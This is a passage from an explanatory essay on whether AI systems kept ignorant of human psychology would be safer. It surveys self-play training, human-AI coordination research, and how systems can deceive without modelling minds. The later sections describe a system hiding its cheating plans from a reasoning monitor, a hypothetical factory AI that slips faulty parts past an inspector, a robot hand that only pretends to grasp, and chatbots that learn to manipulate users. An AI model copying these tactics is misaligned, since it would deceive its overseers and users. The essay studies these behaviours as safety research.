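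Most earlier work on self-play with language models also started from pretrained models, according to *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026). Cowsik and colleagues instead started with two small networks with random parameters. The *generator* writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation. The *learner* trains by predicting the bytes these programs print when run.

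The difficulty is deciding which programs are worth learning from. A reward for unpredictable output would favour random noise, which teaches nothing. Cowsik and colleagues therefore reward the generator for programs that build on what the learner has recently managed to learn:

reward = |*g* · *P*Δθ|.

Here *g* is the learner's gradient on the program's output, Δθ is the change in the learner's parameters over the second half of training so far, and *P* rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does. Noise changes the parameters in directions unrelated to past progress, and a pattern the learner has already mastered hardly changes them, so the program gets little reward for producing either.

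The learner's predictions of English text, images and music improved steadily with more computing power, although it never trained on any of them. By round 512, the generator had discovered a program for the Fibonacci numbers, which random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to find. After seeing a few examples in its input, the learner could also reverse strings and add numbers without further training.

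This is the clearest evidence that computation alone can produce something useful for predicting the real world, but the result is very early. Every model had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used samples of real text and DNA to choose the training settings. A hand-designed artificial grammar also prepared models for text and code better than self-play did.

They explain the results by splitting what a model learns into two parts. Roughly, its prediction error is

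*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*_c^β + *C*/*D*_u^γ,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *E* is the error that remains however good the model gets. *D*_u is the amount of *universal structure* it has learned from, such as copying and recursion, which turns up in many kinds of data. *D*_c is the amount of *contingent information*, meaning facts that happen to be true of a particular world. Self-play can increase *D*_u for as long as there is computing power to spend. It does nothing for *D*_c, because such facts have to come from contact with the world.

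If this account is right, pure self-play would be a very effective way to keep a system ignorant of psychology. But the system would be just as ignorant of other contingent facts, such as the mass of the electron and the sequence of a gene. A useful scientific system would need facts about nature, so developers would still have to supply those while withholding facts about people.

### How much human text can abstract data replace?

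A less extreme approach is to train a model on abstract patterns first and on human text afterwards. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used simple algorithms to generate sequences for tasks such as sorting symbols or removing duplicates. In small experiments, training on balanced brackets raised a model's accuracy at finding an item in a long list from 10% to 98%. The benefits disappeared when the researchers shuffled the best sequences, so the benefits depended on the sequences' structure.

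Models that started with this practice needed 55% as much web text, 67% as much code and 86% as much informal mathematics to predict as well as models that started without it. For web text, about two million abstract tokens replaced nearly 300 million ordinary ones, or roughly 140 ordinary tokens for each abstract one.

Abstract data cannot replace all the text at this rate. Jiang and colleagues found that more abstract data did not always help, and every model still needed ordinary data afterwards. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. Using 45% less text would help a developer who is running out of it a great deal, but it would help much less if the goal were a system that has read nothing by people, because the remaining 55% could still teach the system about people.

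Abstract data may also prepare a model to understand people. In the models that Wu and colleagues altered, theory of mind depended on the ability to keep track of which word belonged where, and training on brackets seems to build a similar ability. A system could acquire such an ability without any information about minds, then learn faster about the first people it met.

### The bet on experience

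In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. They suggest that a model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain physics by spirits in objects. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* summarises their prediction that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience, which will far outgrow the supply of human data. Silver has also compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

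AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence for this view. Nautilus' *Can "Beginner's Mind" Help AI with Creativity?* describes a smaller piece of evidence, an experiment by the start-up Lila Sciences. The researchers removed a model's knowledge of a subject, either by filtering its training data or by training it on other things until it forgot. Models ignorant of dental hygiene had more original ideas for cleaning teeth, including a stone that the user pushes around with the tongue. A better-informed model then made the ideas more practical. On a harder problem, designing neural networks, the ignorant models failed. Not knowing the existing solutions seems to help most when a subject needs little background.

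Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired six senior colleagues, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but the company does not appear to have published any result that would test it.

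The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still expect language models to go a long way. Even if they are wrong, training an AI without human text might not keep it ignorant of human psychology. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the real world, and one of their examples is a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Such an agent could start without any human text and still become an expert on what makes people change their habits.

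Keeping a system inside a simulator would prevent this, but Sutton thinks simulators are too limited. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with Khurram Javed. The two argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world. If they are right, the experience that would make a system most capable would probably include people.

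### Where practice and checking run out

Systems have succeeded at games and formal proofs, where they could make millions of attempts with little computation and a machine could check which ones worked. A participant in the 2021 discussion observed that anything these methods can do in practice is easy in principle to do by brute force. For example, a computer with unlimited time could try every possible game of Go. Garrabrant imagined that a scientific AI might become very good at problems of this kind, and that people would then use it for science.

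The table compares some fields by how easily a system could practise in them.

| Field | Can a computer run the attempt? | What decides whether it worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | Yes, exactly | The rules |
| Formal mathematics | Yes, exactly | A proof checker |
| Programming | Usually | Tests, which can miss errors |
| Chemistry | Approximately, at a cost that rises steeply with accuracy | Laboratory measurements |
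| Medicine | Only small parts of it | Trials that can take years |
| Fundamental physics | Only once a theory is precise enough | Experiments, if anyone can afford them |

Real experiments are too slow for this kind of learning. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a day-long laboratory test, one laboratory would have needed over 13,000 years to run them all, and a thousand laboratories would have needed over 13 years. AlphaFold avoided this delay only because biologists had already spent decades making the measurements it learned from. Few sciences have an archive as large and uniform as the one they built.

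Imperfect simulators cause a different problem, because a system may learn to rely on their errors. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a virtual world, and some found that they could stand on a box and ride it over walls. A system that learns to design bridges in a simulator with a similar flaw might produce designs that hold up in the simulator but would collapse if built.

Even in fields that suit reinforcement learning, people still do much of the work. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* says they usually have to design environments, define tasks and write the programs that check answers, among other things. The company Induction Labs tried to automate some of this by letting a model explore a computer terminal for itself. The company says that a second model, trained on these explorations, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting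 how a terminal responds. This claim covers only a training stage without human supervision, and a terminal still exposes a model to many commands and error messages that people wrote for one another.

Nobody has yet trained a broadly capable scientific system without human text, so Shah's doubt has held up fairly well. The successes suggest a system trained this way could become superhuman at proving formal statements or optimising designs in a good simulator. They give much less reason to think it could decide which theory deserves an expensive experiment, because no machine can check that decision.

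### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Giving up human teaching may also make a system harder to oversee. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages in the middle of a solution. DeepSeek made the next version more readable by training it on examples of clear reasoning and rewarding it for keeping to one language, though the language reward slightly lowered its performance. R1-Zero still reasoned in human languages, but nothing would lead a system trained only on the output of programs to reason in words. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human ways of thinking could make systems harder to interpret.

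Garrabrant thought this risk might still be lower than the risk of using human feedback to teach a system to reason, but he granted that giving no feedback on its reasoning might well be more dangerous.

A 2025 experiment supports his worry about the alternative. OpenAI researchers used a second model to read a system's written reasoning and penalise it for planning to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong enough pressure, the system kept cheating but stopped mentioning its plans, because the feedback had taught it what its overseer would object to.

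But Garrabrant's plan also depends on overseers recognising any thoughts about people, and training without human text removes the words and familiar concepts they would look for. A developer might therefore keep human psychology out of a system but have no good way to confirm it.

However, people can sometimes understand reasoning that a system finds by search. Researchers have extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved more positions that depended on those concepts. Developers can also make the system search among things that people can read. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for short programs that explain its data. People can inspect every step of its reasoning, and a version of it has rediscovered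 equations in physics and the life sciences from noisy measurements.

AlexNot still relies on pattern-matchers that its makers designed around basic human knowledge of things like objects and shapes. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The best language models score far higher. Case and Danger don't recommend returning to systems without neural networks, and they got better results by combining AlexNot with a neural network.

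## What useful work would an ignorant system be unable to do?

Even if developers managed to train an excellent reasoner without human text, they would still have to tell it what they wanted. It would lack information about what people usually mean by a request or leave unsaid. This problem would recur every time they used the system, and training it would also cost more.

### Telling the system what to do

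Shah described this drawback in 2019, in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. He asked how much information it takes to pick out, from all the things an AI system might do, the one its users want. Each bit of information halves the possibilities, so picking one of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits. Shah thought the most useful systems would be those that could obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what people want. But a system with a good idea of what people want already understands them well, at least implicitly. Keeping it ignorant means withholding some of those bits, and Shah concluded that this must make it perform much worse.

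Suppose there are about a million possible designs for Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system, and residents would prefer one if they fully understood them all. Identifying that design takes 20 bits (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Suppose also that only one design in 4,096 does well on travel time, cost and reliability, so these criteria supply 12 bits. That leaves 2⁸, or 256, designs that the system cannot rank. Some might have station exits that open onto a dark underpass, or put the ticket hall on the site of an old cemetery. A system that knows nothing about fear or grief would have to choose at random, with one chance in 256 of finding the best design.

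Shah's argument shows that the system lacks information, but the harm from a wrong choice depends on how much the 256 remaining designs differ in their effects on residents, which the number of missing bits does not determine. A random choice is fine if residents would be almost as happy with any of the designs, but terrible if 250 of them would make part of the city miserable.

People can also supply the missing bits themselves. At an hour per design, one planner could read all 256 designs in about six weeks and pick one. The system learns nothing about the planner if nobody uses that choice to train it. Each further missing bit doubles the reading, so with 20 bits missing, the planner would need about 500 years. This method works only when easily measured qualities have already narrowed the designs to a manageable number.

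If a system doesn't understand people, they have to specify what they want in advance. Kumar and Garrabrant say their approach requires someone to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that don't refer to people, and they admit that such specifications are fragile because they usually leave out something people care about. A specification might require a tram stop within 500 metres of every home but set no limit on noise. The system could then schedule heavy maintenance trains past bedrooms at four in the morning, when the tracks are empty. The planners can add a rule about noise, but only after they notice the problem, and there may be many other omissions.

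General rules of caution don't provide enough information to choose a useful plan. Shah counted "prefer plans with little impact" as only a few bits of information, because it rules out drastic plans without identifying which of the others are good. He worried that an impact rule strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably produce a system that never did anything. He thought most safety methods that seem to avoid human models do so only because they describe how to make a system safe, not how to make it useful. He thought tools with formal specifications might be an exception, but expected their usefulness to be limited.

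A weaker AI that understands people could write the specification for the stronger, ignorant one. Something like this already works in mathematics, where a language model translated AlphaProof's exercises into formal statements. A formal theorem contains little information about the person who wants it proved, but a full specification of a good city would describe in detail what its residents like and fear, and the stronger system would have to read it.

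### Working alongside people

Nobody can write instructions in advance for some work, because the right action depends on what a colleague is about to do. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both score 20 points for each soup.

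Self-play has produced agents that beat people at Go, but it can fail when agents and people have to cooperate. Carroll and colleagues use a small example to show why wrongly expecting a person to play perfectly can be harmless in a competitive game but lead to a bad result in a cooperative one. In the competitive game, the agent might choose a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent might aim for 8 points because it expects its partner to choose the best move. If the partner makes a mistake, they get 1, the worst possible result.

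The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a small network on half of the recordings to imitate a human cook, then trained an agent to work with the imitation. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored significantly higher overall than two kinds of agent that had practised only with other agents. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two.

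Agents trained without human data developed rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everyone to move in one particular direction and kept colliding with their human partners until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, so they stood waiting for someone to serve its soup while the person filled the other.

The imitation cook had only two layers of 64 units. It predicted a player's next move from things like the distance to the nearest onion, without representing what the player believed, so it resembles the models a behaviorist genie would be allowed to use. If so simple a model helps, developers could recover some lost usefulness without giving a system much theory of mind. But a simple model can also mislead a system that relies on it. In the two kitchens where the imitation predicted people poorly, the agent trained with it had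 no clear advantage. A planning program that used a similar imitation got stuck in loops when the researchers tested it with a slightly different simulated cook.

The same weakness appears in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and help one another with a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand. In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues reported that one type of self-play agent scored about 24 out of 25 with itself, but only about 2.5 with separately trained agents of the same type. They then trained agents as if their partners might have swapped the names of the colours, so that a code like "red means play" no longer worked. An agent trained this way, without any human data, averaged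 about 16 points with human partners, compared with about 9 for an ordinary self-play agent.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies around a map of Europe at the same time, and nobody does well without allies. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent from scratch that played a two-player version better than people. But in the full game, it learned a style of play incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, which had picked up human conventions such as leaving certain border areas empty as a sign of good faith. A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents that improved through self-play but stayed close to human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two of these agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

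### Learning to cooperate without human data

These failures came from training with too few kinds of partner, and human data is only one way to add more. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained a group of Overcooked agents by self-play and kept copies from different stages of training, so the group included unskilled players. They then trained a new agent to work well with the whole group. With human partners, it scored significantly higher than both ordinary self-play agents and an agent trained with an imitation of human players. People also strongly preferred working with it.

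The agents in such a group may all want the same thing, even if they differ in skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup earns points more efficiently than tomato soup, so every agent trained by self-play makes onion soup. A human partner who dislikes onions might still want tomato soup. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method spoiled the person's tomato soup, because none of its practice partners had ever wanted to make tomato soup. This is a small version of Shah's problem, since the score did not include what the person wanted.

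Practising with more varied partners has continued to help. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a way to train a set of agents with different habits, and then train one agent to work with all of them. In a test with 25 people, that agent was the only one of four to score above 3.25, the average people achieved with an expert human partner.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that practising in many kitchens might force self-play agents to learn more general ways of cooperating, and Kunal Jha and colleagues found evidence for this in 2025. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained an agent with partners of varying skill in randomly generated kitchens, and also trained it to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. In a test with 73 people, it scored significantly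 higher than five other agents, four of which had trained in the kitchens used for the test. People also rated it the most adaptable.

This result lowers the estimate of how much useful work a ban on human data would rule out, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants the system to stay ignorant, because the agent became useful to people by learning to model them as it worked. To predict what will happen next in the kitchen, the agent has to predict its partner. It had never encountered a person in training, yet it predicted its human partners' movements better than chance. Its internal activity also contained an estimate of a partner's skill, which loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game. With simulated partners, it adapted its behaviour to their skill, for example by filling a different pot when working with a beginner.

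A system that could not learn to model people would lack this kind of flexibility, but its users might partly compensate. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned to anticipate the agents' odd habits and keep out of the way. Workers do the same with industrial machinery, which has no model of them. Adapting like this is manageable when the same people do the same task every day and mistakes do little harm. It would be much harder in an emergency ward, where the staff and the problems change every hour.

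### How much of the economy is left?

Ignorance of human psychology would limit a system more in tasks that are about people, such as teaching or negotiating, than in tasks that only require someone to explain clearly what they want.

| Task | What the system must know about people | Could a written specification replace that knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | Nothing | Yes, the statement is the specification |
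| Design an alloy of a given strength, weight and price | Nothing | Yes |
| Write a payroll program | What the customer means by an incomplete request | Mostly, if someone writes out every rule |
| Plan a transit system | Where people travel and what they dislike | Partly |
| Teach a child fractions | What this child misunderstands and finds discouraging | No |

Economists have no direct measure of how much work falls into each row, but employment trends offer some clues. In "The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market" (2017), David Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US workforce between 1980 and 2012, while jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but less social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Deming suggests that social skills help people divide up work by making it easier to decide who should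 do what. If he is right, even engineering teams would lose something by including a member that could not understand its colleagues.

The share of jobs in technical fields gives a rough idea of what an ignorant system could do. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, computing, mathematics, engineering and science accounted for about 6% of American jobs in 2023 and nearly a tenth of wages. These figures include the time engineers spend with clients, which an ignorant system could not take over, but leave out technical tasks in other jobs, such as scheduling deliveries. Management, sales, teaching, health care and social work employ about a third of American workers, though parts of those jobs, such as measuring a tumour on a scan, require no psychology.

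What people already ask AI systems to do is another clue to what work would be lost. In February 2025 Anthropic matched conversations with Claude to tasks in a US government database of occupations. About 37% matched tasks in computing and mathematics, and roughly another 6% in the sciences. A study of ChatGPT later that year, co-written by Deming, found that only about 4% of messages concerned programming. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages, and most of those asked ChatGPT to improve the user's own text. An ignorant system could not do this well, because it would not know how a customer is likely to react to an email. Both studies describe usage in 2025 rather than economic value, but the difference in their results suggests that the loss would vary greatly from one business to another.

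### What a science-only system could achieve

Wages are a poor guide to the value of a discovery, since a new battery or vaccine can be worth far more than its inventors were paid. Hubinger makes a similar point about STEM AI, his proposed system confined to science and engineering. He thinks the restriction could massively limit its uses, but that solving problems like protein folding or nanotechnology could still bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. He thinks STEM AI could replace a more general system for people who mainly want those gains or cures for major diseases.

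Arbital suggests that a behaviorist genie might be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology. A system that understands only material things could plausibly invent it, but deploying it would involve workers, regulators and neighbours, so people would have to do much of that work. An ignorant system might also design a drug, but doctors would have to persuade patients in a trial to keep taking it.

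Hubinger thinks STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that can't be used to help align the next AI, because its safety depends on the system never thinking about people, or about how to align AI systems with them. It might even make matters worse. If it invented much faster computer chips, for example, anyone could build advanced AI more easily, without being any better at making it safe.

His claim seems slightly too strong. A STEM AI could prove that software meets its specification, or find faster ways to analyse a neural network. Neither task requires modelling people, and both could help alignment researchers. But Shah favoured a ban that Garrabrant had considered on reasoning about agents in general, which would rule out much of the theory of how AI systems pursue goals. Arbital describes a similar drawback of behaviorist genies, which could not help in several obvious ways with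 finding out what people value.

Hubinger suggests that STEM AI could focus on science that would help with alignment indirectly, such as *whole-brain emulation*, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Garrabrant similarly suggested that if an ignorant system could invent reliable brain scanning and much more powerful computers, people could run copies of careful human researchers and let them work on alignment for as long as they needed. The copies would then provide the understanding of people. He called this a silly plan but offered it as proof that the idea was possible. Hubinger is also unsure whether such a project would help.

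### Who would accept the cost?

Shah thought that developers could probably build systems without human models, but that the approach was not "strategically feasible". It would protect people only if developers held off building the most useful AI systems until someone had solved the problems that human models create. He saw two ways this might happen. Countries could coordinate very closely, or one developer could suddenly get so far ahead that nobody else mattered. That developer would then have to perform a *pivotal act*, a single action that changes the world enough to prevent others from building dangerous AI.

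An ignorant system would be badly suited to helping with a pivotal act because it could not predict how governments or the public would respond to its actions. People would have to devise the plan themselves and use the system only to develop a powerful technology. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, though he said he had no strong argument beyond intuition.

In his comment on Arbital, Christiano wrote that it would be "shocking" if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit for the sake of safety". He thought they would do so only if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed and either the world became very well coordinated or a well-coordinated group took it over.

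In the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant argued only for more research. One participant suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could surely have influenced how the world developed. Shah doubted that this would be easy for anyone not already a major power, and another participant pointed out that taking control of the world would not by itself make AI safe. These objections seem right about a pivotal act, but they are weaker against more ordinary uses, such as developing better batteries, which don't require anyone to control the world.

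In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He said that if he could write the laws freely, he might make an exception for AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as they were not trained on internet text or made capable enough to talk or plan. He would drop even this exception if it made a halt harder to agree on.

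Systems of roughly this kind already exist. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from over nine trillion letters of DNA and no ordinary text. Researchers have used Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked in the laboratory. The developers lost nothing important by leaving out human text, because descriptions of people's feelings would hardly help predict a gene. But a system that knows nothing about people could still help someone design a virus that harms them, so the developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data.

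Evo 2 suggests that developers will accept ignorance where they lose little by it. Shah supported steering AI towards fields like physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing, although he did not want to put research effort into avoiding models of humans. A company could build a scientific system this way and still sell a separate chatbot that understands its customers very well. That would avoid most of the commercial loss that Christiano expected, but the ignorance would protect people only from the scientific system.

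Governments or companies would have to agree on the restriction for it to apply to every advanced system. No prominent proposal for coordination in 2026 appears to limit what models may learn about people. The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. It also bans some manipulative techniques. Both rules restrict what companies may do with a system, so a model that has learned a lot about emotions remains legal.

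An agreement to keep models ignorant would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, which is why many proposals for international control rely on limits on computing power. To check that a model was ignorant of people, they would have to examine trillions of tokens of training data, or test the model for knowledge it might not show. A company that secretly broke the agreement would have a far more useful product.

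## Could an ignorant system still deceive or manipulate people?

Keeping a system ignorant of human psychology is worth these drawbacks only if ignorance would make it much worse at misleading people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that it would, but a system can also mislead people without modelling their minds.

A dealer who wants to sell a car with a bad engine might notice that a customer is embarrassed about knowing nothing of engines, and steer him past the subject. She might keep the bonnets of all her cars locked, so that a locked bonnet doesn't suggest a bad engine. Or she might change her sales talk every week and keep whatever sells cars, without learning why it works. Only the first method requires her to understand the customer. Locking the bonnets works on any buyer, and changing the sales talk is trial and error.

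### Why a perfect player bluffs

Bluffing in poker makes sense even against a computer that plays perfectly, though it looks like a psychological skill. *When to Hold Em* (2021), which analyses simplified versions of poker, uses such an opponent to set psychology aside. A game with a single card is enough to show why bluffing still makes sense.

Ana and Ben each put £1 in a pot. Ana draws a card that only she can see. Half the cards in the deck win for her and the other half lose. She can show the card at once, and the winner takes the £2, or she can first bet another £2. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his £1, or he can call by adding £2. If he calls, Ana shows her card and the winner takes the £6.

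If Ana bets only when she has a winning card, Ben should fold every time she bets. She then wins £1 on half the hands and loses £1 on the other half, so she breaks even. If she bets on every card, Ben should always call. She wins £3 as often as she loses £3, and breaks even again.

Now suppose she bets all her winning cards and half her losing ones. In 100 typical hands she bets 75 times, with 50 winning cards and 25 losing ones. If Ben always folds, these bets cost him £75. If he always calls, he loses £150 to the winning cards and wins £75 from the bluffs, again losing £75 overall. He wins back £25 from the 25 hands when she doesn't bet. Ana therefore makes £50 per 100 hands whatever Ben does.

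With a pot of *p* and a bet of *b*, the share of her bets that should be bluffs is

*b* / (*p* + 2*b*),

which is one third here. Nothing in the formula describes Ben. If he calls half of her bets, Ana can't gain by changing her strategy either, and the two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing alone.

A program can find this balance by playing against a copy of itself, without being told what a bluff is. Early on it might bet only its winning cards, so the copy learns to fold. Bluffing then becomes profitable, so the program bluffs more until the copy learns to call. With a suitable training method, these swings shrink, and the program ends up bluffing at about the rate the formula gives.

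Ana would still gain from understanding Ben. If he is timid and folds 70% of the time, she should bluff with every losing card, which earns her £70 per 100 hands instead of £50. But if he notices and starts to call every bet, she is back to breaking even. The equilibrium strategy earns less from a timid player, but it needs no information about him and he can't exploit it.

### Programs that bluffed experts

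*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm) describes Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019. Pluribus learned its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves and using no records of human games. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better or worse every other available action would have done, then chose the better ones more often. This training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing.

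During a real game, Pluribus calculates how it would act with every hand it could be holding and balances its bets across all of them before acting on the cards it has. If it bet only its best hands, opponents would know to fold. Brown told Popular Science that the program focuses on "playing a strategy that's unpredictable".

Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker over 12 days against groups of five professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million playing the game. It won about five big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet), which is a very high rate at that level. Jason Les, one of the professionals, repeatedly fell for its bluffs, according to Hernandez (2019). Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, though they could study its habits throughout the match. It used the same strategy against cautious and reckless players.

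Stratego depends even more on concealment. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank becomes known only when it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on an online platform. DeepNash learned by playing against itself and did not calculate which pieces an opponent was likely to have.

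In one game, DeepNash used a scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an opponent's 8 as though the scout were the 10, the strongest. The opponent moved in a spy, the only piece that beats a 10 by attacking it, and lost the spy to the scout. In another game, the opponent mistook DeepNash's real 10 for a weaker piece, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. DeepNash also hid information by passing up a capture. It could have taken a 6 with its 9 but gave the move no weight, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9.

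Perolat and colleagues point out that words like "bluffing" and "deception" describe how such moves look to a human observer. Even so, the opponent with the spy ended up with a false belief and acted on it, which is what matters to someone worried about an AI that misleads its overseers.

Two details weaken the evidence from DeepNash. The developers improved the program by using weaknesses that Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, found in successive versions, so some human knowledge of the game did shape it. Its opponents were also weaker than its results suggest. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left the platform by the time DeepNash played there, and that those who remained did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, where players did know, DeepNash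 won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The researchers had told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him and given him three weeks to look for weaknesses. Players who studied its games found its pieces unusually hard to identify. It used some common bluffs less often than people do, and it also tried bluffs that people consider too risky.

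One of Ataraxos's networks predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, but it learned from games between copies of the program. Against Niemeijer, it was in effect guessing where a copy of itself would have placed them. Those guesses still gave it some information about him, since strong players have to solve the same problems, much as Leela can predict many human chess moves. This is reasoning about agents in general, which Garrabrant was unsure whether to prohibit. These results are a reason to take that question seriously, because a rule against modelling humans would still allow Ataraxos to bluff them.

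The computing power needed to train such programs for faster games is also falling. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors to play a real-time strategy game in which players cannot see the whole board. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

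### What a game supplies

Like AlphaGo Zero, these programs practised under fixed rules with known payoffs, which let Ataraxos play about 163 million games against itself. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work on other problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, but nobody has a simulator of an engineer deciding whether to trust a design.

Where the payoffs are known, though, the same logic applies outside games. Suppose a factory's AI supplies parts to an inspector. Each inspection costs £10 and catches any fault, and each faulty part that gets through costs £1,000. If 1% of parts are faulty, inspecting a part costs as much on average as letting it through. An AI that gained from passing off faulty parts could keep the share just below 1%, and the inspector would have no financial reason to check. The AI could do this without knowing whether the inspector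 is lazy, proud or tired, as long as it knew both costs and assumed that he wanted to save money.

Keeping a system ignorant of psychology gives no protection in a case like this, but withholding budgets, inspection rates and penalties might. Developers would then have to treat these as information about people, although they don't look like psychology and an engineering system may need some of them.

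The guarantee behind Ana's strategy also disappears in most real situations. It holds when there are two players and one's gain is exactly the other's loss. Brown and Sandholm stress that when more players each choose an equilibrium strategy separately, their combined strategies may not be an equilibrium. Pluribus still did well at a six-player table, but poker players all compete for the same chips. An AI and its overseers share some aims and not others, and they communicate in words. A poker bet is frightening because the rules force opponents to risk chips to stay in the hand, whereas a sentence misleads only people who understand it as intended, so a liar has to know something about how listeners interpret what they hear.

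### Keeping whatever works

A stick insect knows nothing about birds, but it looks like a twig because birds ate the insects that looked less like twigs. Developers can produce deception in the same way if they repeatedly keep only what looks good to them.

Repeated debugging, which *Thoughts on Human Models* calls "outer-loop optimisation", is one example. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about it but thought it weaker than optimisation inside the system, and a rough count supports that view. If a team goes through 200 rounds of debugging and each time keeps the best-looking of four versions, its choices carry at most 400 bits about what passes review, at two bits per choice. That is far less than the roughly 290,000 bits carried by the million verdicts in the earlier example, but it is plenty for selecting a simple trick.

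The best-known example of such a trick comes from training with human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which one looked better. A network learned to predict their choices, and each robot learned to do what the network scored highly. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

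That system began with no information about people. The network that predicted people's choices was a human model in the broad sense, but it had nothing like theory of mind. The hand did not need to represent a viewer with a false belief, because it moved in various ways and this movement scored well.

By 2024 developers routinely trained language models on human approval. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that such training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. People who had a few minutes to check its work became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers in reading comprehension, and 18 points more likely in programming. The same year, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, and some learned to manipulate users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots could learn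 to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else.

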